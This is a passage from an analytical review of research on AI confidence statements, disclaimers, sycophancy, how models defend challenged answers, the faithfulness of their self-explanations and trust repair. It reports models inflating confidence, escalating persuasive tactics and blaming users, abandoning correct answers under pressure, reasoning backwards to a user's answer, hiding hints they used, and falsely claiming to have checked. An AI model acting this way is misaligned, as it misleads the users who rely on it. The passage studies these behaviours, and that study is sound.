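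People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. Stated confidence is therefore most inflated on the questions where users most need a warning.

Some models do much better than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

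A Brier score depends partly on how many questions a model answers correctly, so this ranking reflects more than how well each model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. But a model that guessed among the four options and gave its confidence as 25 percent every time would score about 0.19. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain their scores.

Models are also poor at predicting whether they will succeed at a long task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers dropped 13 that were already solved or badly stated.

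| Model's stated chance | Conjectures | Successes it predicted | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 22 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 conjectures, but it settled nine. That is still a remarkable piece of mathematics, and the forecasts were useful for ranking the conjectures, scoring 71 percent on the ranking test. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance, and only 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the ones it rated most likely to be settled.

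The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose the conjectures it was most confident about, and anyone who chooses tasks this way will pick many that they have overrated. The nine successes also overlap, since one method settled three of them and another settled two.

Other studies found overconfidence on tasks that the model hadn't chosen. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict whether they could complete computer tasks by typing commands. On the easier of two tests, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder test, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

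Working on a task doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging its own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked models, after they had finished a task, how likely it was that they had succeeded. A version of Gemini estimated 77 percent, when the actual success rate was 22 percent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through a task. After failures, some models lowered their estimates and made better decisions, but others didn't.

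This partly settles whether a model's statements about its accuracy meet Šekrst's condition that the state they describe must help produce the words. The relevant state seems to exist. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but that its stated confidence depends on a nearly unrelated pattern. "I am 90 percent sure" can therefore be a poor report of information the model has.

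Training can narrow the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that lowered the average stated confidence of Llama-3-8B, a small and fairly old model, from 87 to 40 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 35 percent.

A model can often accurately indicate which of two answers it is more confident in. The confidence percentages it gives are much less trustworthy, especially on hard tasks, unless someone has checked them against its results on similar questions.

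### What users make of stated confidence

A model's internal uncertainty may never reach the user. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the probability that a model assigned internally to its answer with the probability that people gave it after reading the model's explanation. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now outdated. On a test of how well the probabilities ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, the models' internal probabilities scored between 75 and 78 percent, while people's estimates scored about 60. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

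Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

When the researchers counted only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging the model's answers. Their own answers didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

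Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In the trivia experiment of *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96 percent of the time if it began "I am certain it's", 68 percent if it began "I'm fairly sure it's", 52 percent if it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 4 percent if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

In the best-known experiment on such phrases, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the engine's answers began with an expression of doubt. Another group had no AI system, but participants in every group could search the web.

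| Group | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 81% | 64% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% |
| No AI system | 58% | 74% |

When the system expressed uncertainty, people agreed with it less and their accuracy rose, though only the phrase "I'm not sure, but" made a statistically significant difference. It is hard to infer reliance from agreement, since people who never saw the system's answers still matched 58 percent of them. When the system said it wasn't sure, 57 percent of people reported basing their answer on what it told them, compared with 73 percent when it expressed no doubt. They also searched the web more often, 34 percent of the time compared with 23 percent. On measures of trust, people who saw "I'm not sure, but" were less willing to use the system again but thought it no less competent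 or honest.

The benefit of expressing doubt depends on how often the system is wrong. In an exploratory analysis, adding "I'm not sure, but" to a correct answer lowered people's accuracy from 92 to 89 percent, while adding it to a wrong answer raised their accuracy from 44 to 52 percent. On those rough figures, adding the phrase at random helps only if the system is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. With a more accurate system, it would lower people's accuracy overall unless the system expressed doubt mostly when it was wrong.

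Later work is less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a similar experiment with 192 people, and showed them a model's own estimates of its uncertainty in three formats. The effects differed by format and by what the researchers measured:

- Agreement rose from 67 to 73 percent when red shading marked the uncertain words. The other formats made no detectable difference.
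- Checking fell when a diagram showed the uncertainty of each step in the reasoning. People clicked on a link for 32 percent of answers instead of 56, and searched the web for 25 percent instead of 34.
- Accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in every group, with no significant differences.

The researchers suggest that the model's estimates were often overconfident, which would limit how much any format could help. The diagram may also have looked so thorough that people felt no need to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes another experiment in which three remedies reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the system.

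Stating confidence is difficult partly because people disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI systems. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought that a very confident system must already have checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". For that user, "I am very confident" would have the same effect as ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked Varghese, even if the model was not claiming to have checked anything.

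Warren and colleagues also tested confidence labels, percentages and source labels on 5,151 people. These had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy a chatbot seemed, and the effects vanished once participants learned whether its answer was right. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people are much better at judging an adviser when they get feedback.

### Candour as a tactic

Admitting a fault can also make a speaker more persuasive. Researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions points against its own case. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of the experiments, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, found that two-sided messages persuade better than one-sided ones if they answer the opposing points. Those that only mention the opposing points tend to persuade less well than one-sided messages, except in advertising, where they are about as persuasive and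 more credible.

The usual explanation is that people expect a seller to hide faults, so a seller who admits one seems honest. This inference is sensible as long as honest sellers admit faults more often than dishonest ones do, which stops being true once dishonest sellers learn to admit trivial faults.

Suppose the model tells the woman that it sometimes misspells the names of medicines, but not that it gives wrong answers to one in ten questions about combining them. The admission is true, but it also suggests that the model is open about its weaknesses, so she may take its silence about combinations as a sign that it handles them well. This could happen without anyone planning it, since training could favour small admissions simply because the people who rate the model's replies like them.

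There is little direct evidence that people react to AI systems this way. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that some participants took a warning about AI errors as a sign of honesty, and that it made one of them more confident in the information. But this was an exploratory survey of 52 people, and the finding comes from their written comments. Kim and colleagues found that people were less willing to use the system when it expressed doubt, which suggests that frequently admitting doubt about its answers is a poor way for a system to win trust. They still warn that someone could add expressions of uncertainty to a model's output to make it more persuasive, whether or not it was true. A few of their participants guessed that the system expressed doubt to seem thoughtful or protect its credibility.

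Admitting a conflict of interest can backfire in a different way. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins they saw briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could look more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. When the second group had to disclose their incentive, they inflated their advice further. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and did worse than estimators whose advisers had disclosed nothing.

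The researchers suggested that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, and that some exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. It is doubtful that a model could feel freer in this sense, but a company might if it thought a notice had fulfilled its duty to users. The estimators' problem applies more directly. From "My developer earns money when you use me," the woman learns which way an answer might lean but not how far, so she can't work out how much to discount it.

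An admission informs a user if it helps her decide when to rely on the model, and if the model would have said something different had the facts been different. "About one in ten of my answers on combining medicines is wrong" meets both conditions, assuming the figure comes from a real test. It may also raise her opinion of the model's honesty. This isn't manipulative, because the model has given her relevant evidence against itself. An admission chosen for its effect can be just as true, but it differs in what the model leaves out. She can't see this from a single reply, but someone who has the test results can check whether the faults the model admits are the ones that matter most.

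### Warnings on everything

A model can also admit its limits too indiscriminately. ChatGPT's users see a notice that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. This is true, and a beginner may not know it. But the notice appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it would score 50 percent on the ranking test. A user who took it literally would check everything important, but it probably won't prompt any checking by someone who has seen it a thousand times.

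Todkar compared warnings in small type, in bold and in a banner at the top, and found no significant difference in how much people said the warning had influenced them. The average rating for each type was between 3.2 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Passages with no warning averaged 3.1, so these ratings are weak evidence of what warnings do. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) similarly points out that a label doesn't prove that anyone will check an answer before acting on it.

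Chatbots' medical warnings have become rare. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that researchers gave health questions and medical images to models from about 15 companies, and only about 1 percent of outputs from 2025 included a warning that the system was not qualified to give medical guidance. Losing these warnings matters more if they had appeared mainly on doubtful answers than if they had been the same on every answer.

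A model can also withhold its doubtful answers, but if it can't tell very well which ones are wrong, it will withhold many correct ones too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent means discarding more than half of the correct answers. If the model instead gives the answer along with a specific doubt, users still get the correct answers and can decide which answers to check. Microsoft recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" in its design guidance, and advises developers to test them with their own users because such measures can backfire.

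### One answer, three ways

Suppose the model gives the woman the same answer about her medicines in three different forms:

- A bare assurance: "Yes, you can take them together. I'm confident about this."
- A blanket disclaimer: "Yes, you can take them together. I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please consult a professional."
- A specific statement: "Yes, at the usual doses. Neither leaflet lists an interaction between them. I don't know whether you have kidney problems, which could change the answer. To check, look under 'Other medicines' in each leaflet, and ask a pharmacist if you have ever had kidney trouble."

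The model's assurance helps the user only if she knows how often its confident answers are right. The disclaimer would fit any of its answers, so it gives her no more reason to call a pharmacist about this question than about any other.

The specific statement shows her which part of the answer she can check in a document and which part depends on a fact about her that the model doesn't have. If she knows her kidneys are healthy, she can set that doubt aside, and if she has had kidney trouble, she knows what to ask. The model may still have invented what it said about the leaflets, and it can mention only the doubts it has identified. But if one of the leaflets does list an interaction, she will find it under the heading the model told her to read.

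## Explaining and defending a doubted answer

Suppose the woman reads the specific statement about her medicines and tells the model she still thinks it is wrong. The model can defend its answer, withdraw it or explain it. Any of these may be right, depending on what she said and whether the answer is correct, but each can also raise her trust in a model that has made a mistake.

### A model that argued back

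The best-known study of a model defending doubted answers is *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Akshita Joshi, Katherine Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Karim Lakhani. They observed consultants at Boston Consulting Group using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a business case. The consultants had financial data and interview notes from a fictitious company and had to recommend which one of its clothing brands to invest in. The researchers deliberately chose a task that was too hard for GPT-4.

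Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that 72 consultants tried to check the model's suggestions and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. In *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which presumably includes those who never challenged the model. Those who did challenge it checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or simply disagreed. The researchers sorted the model's replies into 14 persuasive tactics and grouped these under Aristotle's appeals to credibility, logic and emotion.

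They found that the model's replies escalated in three stages:

1. When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, the model defended it with more statistics and other information. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analysis that nobody had asked for.
2. When the consultant pressed further, the model apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances about how hard it had worked, but kept its conclusion.
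3. When the consultant still wasn't satisfied, the model drew on a wider range of tactics, combining claims about its credibility with further arguments and attempts to build rapport.

One appeal to credibility was "I apologize for the confusion — it seems you did not provide any financial data", which shifted the blame to the consultant. Appeals to logic included comparisons with precise-looking figures that supported the original recommendation. Appeals to emotion included telling consultants "You are correct in your assessment" and using "we" to describe the work as shared.

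Skills4Good AI, a company that sells AI training to lawyers, counts 132 challenges and claims that all of them led to escalation. Walsh's more cautious summary is that models often respond this way.

### Objections to the study

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, objects that GPT-4 is out of date, that the business case may not have a correct answer, and that defending an answer is normal. A business student might also defend an analysis against a professor's expert judgement.

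The first criticism is fair. We can't assume that the models of late 2026 escalate as GPT-4 did, and most recent tests measure how often models give in, which reveals little about how they argue when they don't. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It sorts users' challenges into six types, such as disputing a fact, asking for a source or questioning the model's competence, and words each criticism at three strengths. For example, a mild challenge to a fact is "I don't think that's quite right", and a strong one is "That's completely false". Both give the model the same information, so a model that defends itself much harder against the second is responding to tone.

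The consultants' study couldn't separate tone from content in this way. A consultant who pushed harder probably also raised more points, and an adviser should say more when there are more points to answer. Some of what the researchers call escalation may therefore have been thoroughness.

The second criticism matters less than it seems to. If the right brand is open to dispute, the study can't show that GPT-4 talked people into a mistake, but many of GPT-4's tactics were poor whatever the right answer was. It could have used an apology that concedes nothing, a compliment or an assurance of effort to defend any recommendation against any objection. The remark about the missing financial data is different, because it would help a consultant who had forgotten to paste in the data but would be a false excuse if the data was there.

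This is also the best reply to the third criticism. Defending an answer is fine, and a model that is right should do it. But a good student would defend an analysis by answering the professor's point, without first praising the professor's eye for detail. By that standard, the first stage of escalation is the hardest to judge, because some of the added statistics may have been relevant, and the second stage is the easiest to condemn.

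Counting tactics also can't measure how many consultants changed their minds because of them. Randazzo worries that people accept the output because the model has persuaded them or worn them down. That is plausible, but in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a model that used manipulative techniques three times as often was not generally more persuasive.

### A model that gives way

Most research on challenged answers is about the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. For example, a sycophantic model may drop a correct answer because the user objects.

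Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested nine models on multiple-choice questions, including a set from 13 academic and professional fields such as law and health. After a model answered a question, a simulated user spent three turns arguing for a different answer, which was a plausible wrong one if the model had been right and the correct one if it had been wrong. Each message began by asserting that the user's answer was "actually" the correct one. Some messages stopped there, and others added an appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authority or emotion. After each turn, the researchers asked the model the original question again and kept this check out of the conversation history.

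The table shows results for five of the models after three turns on the academic and professional questions. The last column is the second figure minus the first, so a model that always told good corrections from bad ones would score 100.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 85% | 34 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 96% | 25 points |
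| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 85% | 17 points |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 83% | 95% | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 99% | 2 points |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56 percent to 27 percent after three turns of misleading argument. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, agreed with almost anything. Its 99 percent rate of accepting valid corrections would look admirable if measured alone, but it also accepted misleading arguments 97 percent of the time.

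These models are old, and the questions were hard for them. A model that is right only about half the time has some reason to defer to someone who seems to know the subject, and it can't easily detect an invented statistic in the user's message. Accepting a false argument on a hard question is a more forgivable mistake than backing down when asked "are you sure?".

Models do that too. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this question alone led models to change 4 to 11 percent of their answers. When users asserted something false, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 13 to 27.5 percent of cases. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did so in 18 percent.

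Very small models do much worse. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two such models' answers to trivia questions. The models changed about 42 percent of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 13 percent of their wrong answers. At those rates, a model with 70 of 100 answers right would lose about 29 right answers and gain about 4 if a user challenged all of them.

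Recent results vary widely. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which a user kept repeating a falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed the falsehood in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it. These figures are much lower than those of Tan and colleagues, probably because it is easier to be sure about a square than about a law exam question, and because repeating a claim adds no argument that could mislead the model.

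*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a less reassuring report by UNESCO and University College London. Researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly, then disagreed with the models, posed as experts or argued from made-up evidence. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't break the results down by model, so Illingworth held 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only ChatGPT gave ground, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist.

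Current models clearly differ in this respect. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies between June and September 2026. In each scene the user pushed four times. In one scene, a user who claimed to teach mathematics insisted on something false and became contemptuous. For its second set of scenes, the study kept only those in which some models on a panel of 11 had held their position and others had abandoned it. This makes the scenes good for comparing models, but the share of models that gave way in them can't be read as the share that would give way in ordinary use.

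### Evidence and insistence

GPT-4 defended its answers more forcefully as the consultants challenged them more, while sycophantic models give in sooner. In both cases the reply changes with the user's insistence, when it should change with the user's evidence.

A model should still take a bare objection seriously. Suppose it is right on 80 of 100 questions, and users object to 20 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. They will object to 16 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so an objection lowers the chance that the answer is right from 80 percent to 57 percent (16 out of 28). That gives the model good reason to check its answer again. If the user then repeats the objection in capital letters, the chance should hardly change, because people who have objected once will often repeat themselves whether or not they are right.

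The numbers would be different for other users. A pharmacist who objects to an answer about medicines is more likely to be right than most people, so her objection should count for more. But a model usually can't check that she is a pharmacist, and anyone can claim to be one, as Illingworth did.

In the woman's case, a good reply would depend on what she said:

- If she writes "That can't be right", the model should check its answer. If it finds no mistake, it should keep the answer, give its reason and mention what would change its mind.
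- If she writes "You're wrong, you're always wrong", the model should give the same reply, perhaps more briefly.
- If she copies out a line from the leaflet that warns against the other medicine, the model should withdraw its answer at once, however politely or rudely she puts it.

Researchers have begun to test for this. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a pressure message, which disagrees without adding any information, from an evidence message, such as a reference note that bears on the question. According to the paper, training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at learning from evidence. *BeliefScope* (2026) criticises earlier tests for keeping the evidence fixed while varying the pressure. When a user both insists and offers a new fact, such tests can't show which changed the model's answer.

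*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out that a model which concedes less will abandon fewer right answers but also accept fewer valid corrections. Suppose one model abandons 10 percent of its right answers and accepts 20 percent of valid corrections, while another abandons 30 percent and accepts 90 percent. A test of resistance alone would favour the first model, even though it rejects most valid corrections. The study therefore combines the two rates using signal detection theory, which separates how readily a model concedes from how well it distinguishes valid corrections from mistaken challenges.

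Tan and colleagues tried to train Llama-3.1-8B both to refute misleading arguments and to accept correct ones. They showed the model pairs of replies and trained it to prefer the better one. On a separate set of questions about safety, its accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from 4 to 77 percent. They also report that this training made the model more receptive to corrections, while training it only to resist persuasion did not.

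Models still have difficulty recognising good evidence. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accept a user's rebuttal more readily if it includes reasoning, even flawed reasoning, and suggests that a rebuttal's length may matter more than its quality. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gave 19 models the relevant evidence along with the question. More evidence helped when the user was neutral, but many models still moved away from the evidence when the user disagreed with it. So even if the woman has pasted in both leaflets, a model may fail her if she has also made clear which answer she expects.

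### Agreement can win trust too

A model can also promote itself by giving way when a user doubts its answer, because people tend to like those who agree with them, and this can make them trust the model more.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 models sided with people who asked for personal advice. On general questions, the models endorsed the user's actions 47 percent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where readers had judged the writer to be at fault. The models found the writer not at fault in 51 percent of these posts.

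They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers that they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

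| Compared with the critical model | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Trust in the model's performance | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's morals | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Trust in performance meant rating the model as dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. A model doesn't show any of these qualities by agreeing with someone about a quarrel. In the first experiment, the flattering reply also contradicted the readers' verdict, so if the readers were right, people put more trust in the less accurate adviser. Participants called the agreeable model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one.

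The effects on trust were small, and the experiments had no neutral model for comparison. The critical model was instructed to treat people's behaviour as unjustified, which may have been unfair to some people who brought their own disputes. Part of the gap in trust could therefore come from annoyance at being criticised, and a tactful model that disagreed only when it had good reason to might lose less trust.

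Agreeing with someone from the start is also different from agreeing after a challenge. If a model tells a user that two medicines are safe together, then says the opposite just because she expressed doubt, she has reason to doubt both answers. Cheng and colleagues didn't test such reversals. Some users would probably notice the reversal and trust the model less, while others would take it as a sign that the model listens.

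In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) similarly found that AI systems' personalised, positive and persuasive language seemed to help build trust among 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support. It also seemed to discourage them from keeping in mind that they were talking to a machine.

This complicates the choice for developers. If a company trained its model never to argue for itself, users might trust the model even more, without having any better reason to. Cheng and colleagues warn that training on users' ratings could also favour sycophancy.

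### Whether a model's explanation is true

Instead of insisting on its answer or giving in, a model can explain itself. It may offer reasons why the answer is correct, and an account of how it arrived at the answer. The woman can check the reasons against a leaflet. The account is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic examined one such account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to add 36 and 59, and traced the activity inside it. One part of the model estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

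The model gave the right answer, and the method it described would have produced that answer. But it had learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, and had learned to do sums in some other way. Its explanation was therefore inaccurate, but there is no reason to call it a lie. Reply F, the sincere but inaccurate explanation, is a case of this kind.

A second example in the same research is more directly relevant to challenges. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, which it couldn't do reliably, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model replied that the cosine was 0.8, so the result was 4. The tracing indicated that it had found the 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. Its reply would have looked like independent confirmation to the user.

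These are two examples from one model, and the tracing methods reveal only part of what happens inside it. Other researchers have tested faithfulness on a larger scale without looking inside the model. They ask a question twice, once with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is there, the hint must have influenced it, and an honest account would mention this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another group at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used such a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, while DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

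Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. These written steps often affect the answer, especially when a problem is too hard to solve without them. That is a reason to expect them to be more faithful than an account written afterwards, but they can still leave out something decisive. *Correction or Manipulation?* cites further work in which models, when asked, denied having used a hint.

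That study also asks models that have just backed down whether the user's message led them to reconsider. This is a good question because a model that gave way to pressure could easily reply that it had reviewed the evidence. The user would then believe that her objection had survived a review that never happened. ChatGPT made the same kind of claim to defend an answer when it told Schwartz that it had double-checked Varghese.

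### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if it helped people see when an answer was wrong. The evidence on this is mixed, and how easily people can check the explanation seems to matter most.

Some explanations raise trust without containing any information. In a well-known experiment of the 1970s, people asked to jump the queue for a photocopier, and "because I have to make copies" worked nearly as well as a real reason when the request was small. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) drew on this experiment to test a nutrition app whose recommendations came with either real or empty explanations. The results suggested that the empty explanations could produce similar levels of trust. This was an early study with a simple app, however, and in the photocopier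 experiment the empty reason stopped working when the request was large. People may look harder at an explanation when more depends on it.

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In an experiment with 1,192 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had an AI system classify news headlines as true or false, with or without an explanation. Explanations that argued for a wrong verdict changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than a wrong verdict with no explanation. Neither a reflective style of thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected people. It did help when an explanation didn't logically support the verdict, because people then found it less credible. They could notice that gap without knowing whether the headline was true, but there was no gap to notice when the argument was logical and only its premise was false.

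Kim, who led the experiment on "I'm not sure, but", reported a similar result in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found more encouraging results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They had people solve mazes with the help of a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if the system also marked its route. Checking whether a marked line runs into a wall takes a few seconds, while solving the maze takes much longer. In easy mazes the marked route made little difference, because people could already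 check the answer easily.

For most questions people ask a model, an explanation is harder to check than the marked route in the maze. An explanation of why two medicines don't interact may mention a liver enzyme, and someone who has never heard of the enzyme can't tell whether the model has described it correctly. A longer explanation wouldn't help her check the answer and might only make her more confident in it, as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Telling her where each medicine's leaflet lists interactions would let her check the answer herself, as the marked route did for people solving the maze.

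### Reply F reconsidered

Suppose the inaccurate explanation in reply F reads, "I compared the active ingredients in both medicines and found that the body breaks them down by different routes, so they don't interfere with each other."

The user could confirm the claim about the body with a pharmacist or in a reference work. The model's statement that it compared the ingredients is poor evidence that it was careful, because a model that had only repeated a familiar phrase from its training text could have written the same sentence.

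The evidence on faithfulness also affects whether F is manipulation. Under Noggle's account, F's sincerity excuses it, but that excuse is weak for a model in late 2026, because its developer has had ample warning that models' explanations of their own reasoning are often wrong. A company that keeps presenting these explanations to users as reports of what happened is careless at best, even if nothing in the model marks them as false.

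For Klenk, whether an explanation is manipulative depends on why the model gives it. The study of empty explanations suggests that raters might reward any explanation because it is reassuring. In that case, F is manipulative in Klenk's sense, and so would be a faithful explanation that the model gave for the same reason. A developer could test whether raters do this by comparing how they score sound and empty explanations.

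Developers can improve the reply without settling the question. The model could leave out the story about itself and write, "The body breaks these two medicines down by different routes, and neither leaflet lists an interaction." That gives the woman every reason F gave her and adds one she can check at home. If the system did open the leaflets, it can also show her the pages.

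## Winning back trust after an error

Suppose the model tells the woman that she can take her two medicines together, and this time it is wrong. A pharmacist points out the interaction, and she tells the model. She now has good reason to trust it less. Trust repair is whatever a person or system says or does after an error to restore lost trust. Most research on trust repair uses robots, and a smaller amount uses chatbots.

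### Four replies to a mistake

Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes four verbal strategies, each of which is supposed to work differently:

- An apology expresses regret and encourages forgiveness: "I'm sorry, I got that wrong."
- A denial rejects the blame or shifts it to someone else: "My answer was right. You must have given me the wrong name." Esterwood describes denials as working by misinforming.
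- An explanation gives the cause of the failure and works by informing: "I looked at only one of the two leaflets."
- A promise turns attention from the past to the future, and so encourages forgetting: "I'll check both leaflets from now on."

These labels don't show which replies are honest. If the woman did give the wrong name, the denial is true and the model should say so, while an explanation can be made up.

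The effect of each strategy also depends on what kind of failure people think they have seen. A competence failure comes from a lack of skill or knowledge. An integrity failure breaks a principle that the other person accepts, such as keeping one's word. In a benevolence failure, the system serves someone else at the user's expense. Esterwood and Robert (2022) noted that experiments with robots had not explicitly examined benevolence failures. This gap matters because a model that favoured its developer's products would be failing in this way.

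### Why admitting a fault can cost more than denying it

The contrast between competence and integrity comes from research on people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), participants played hiring managers and watched an interview with an accountant accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly. In one version the accountant was accused of not knowing the tax rules, and in the other of making the error deliberately. The accountant either apologised, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but the reverse was true when it was dishonesty.

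Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, explain this by how people weigh good and bad evidence. Skilled people make mistakes fairly often, so a mistake is weak evidence against someone's skill, and a mathematician who solves a hard problem is still a good mathematician after slipping up on an addition. But honest people rarely cheat on purpose, so one admitted case is strong evidence that a student is a cheat, even if they were honest in every other exam. Because an apology admits the act, it damages trust much more after deliberate cheating than after a mistake.

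Fuoli et al. point out in *Denial outperforms apology* that researchers studying corporate crises have generally considered apology the best strategy, while experiments on trust between individuals have consistently found that an apology can lose more trust than a denial.

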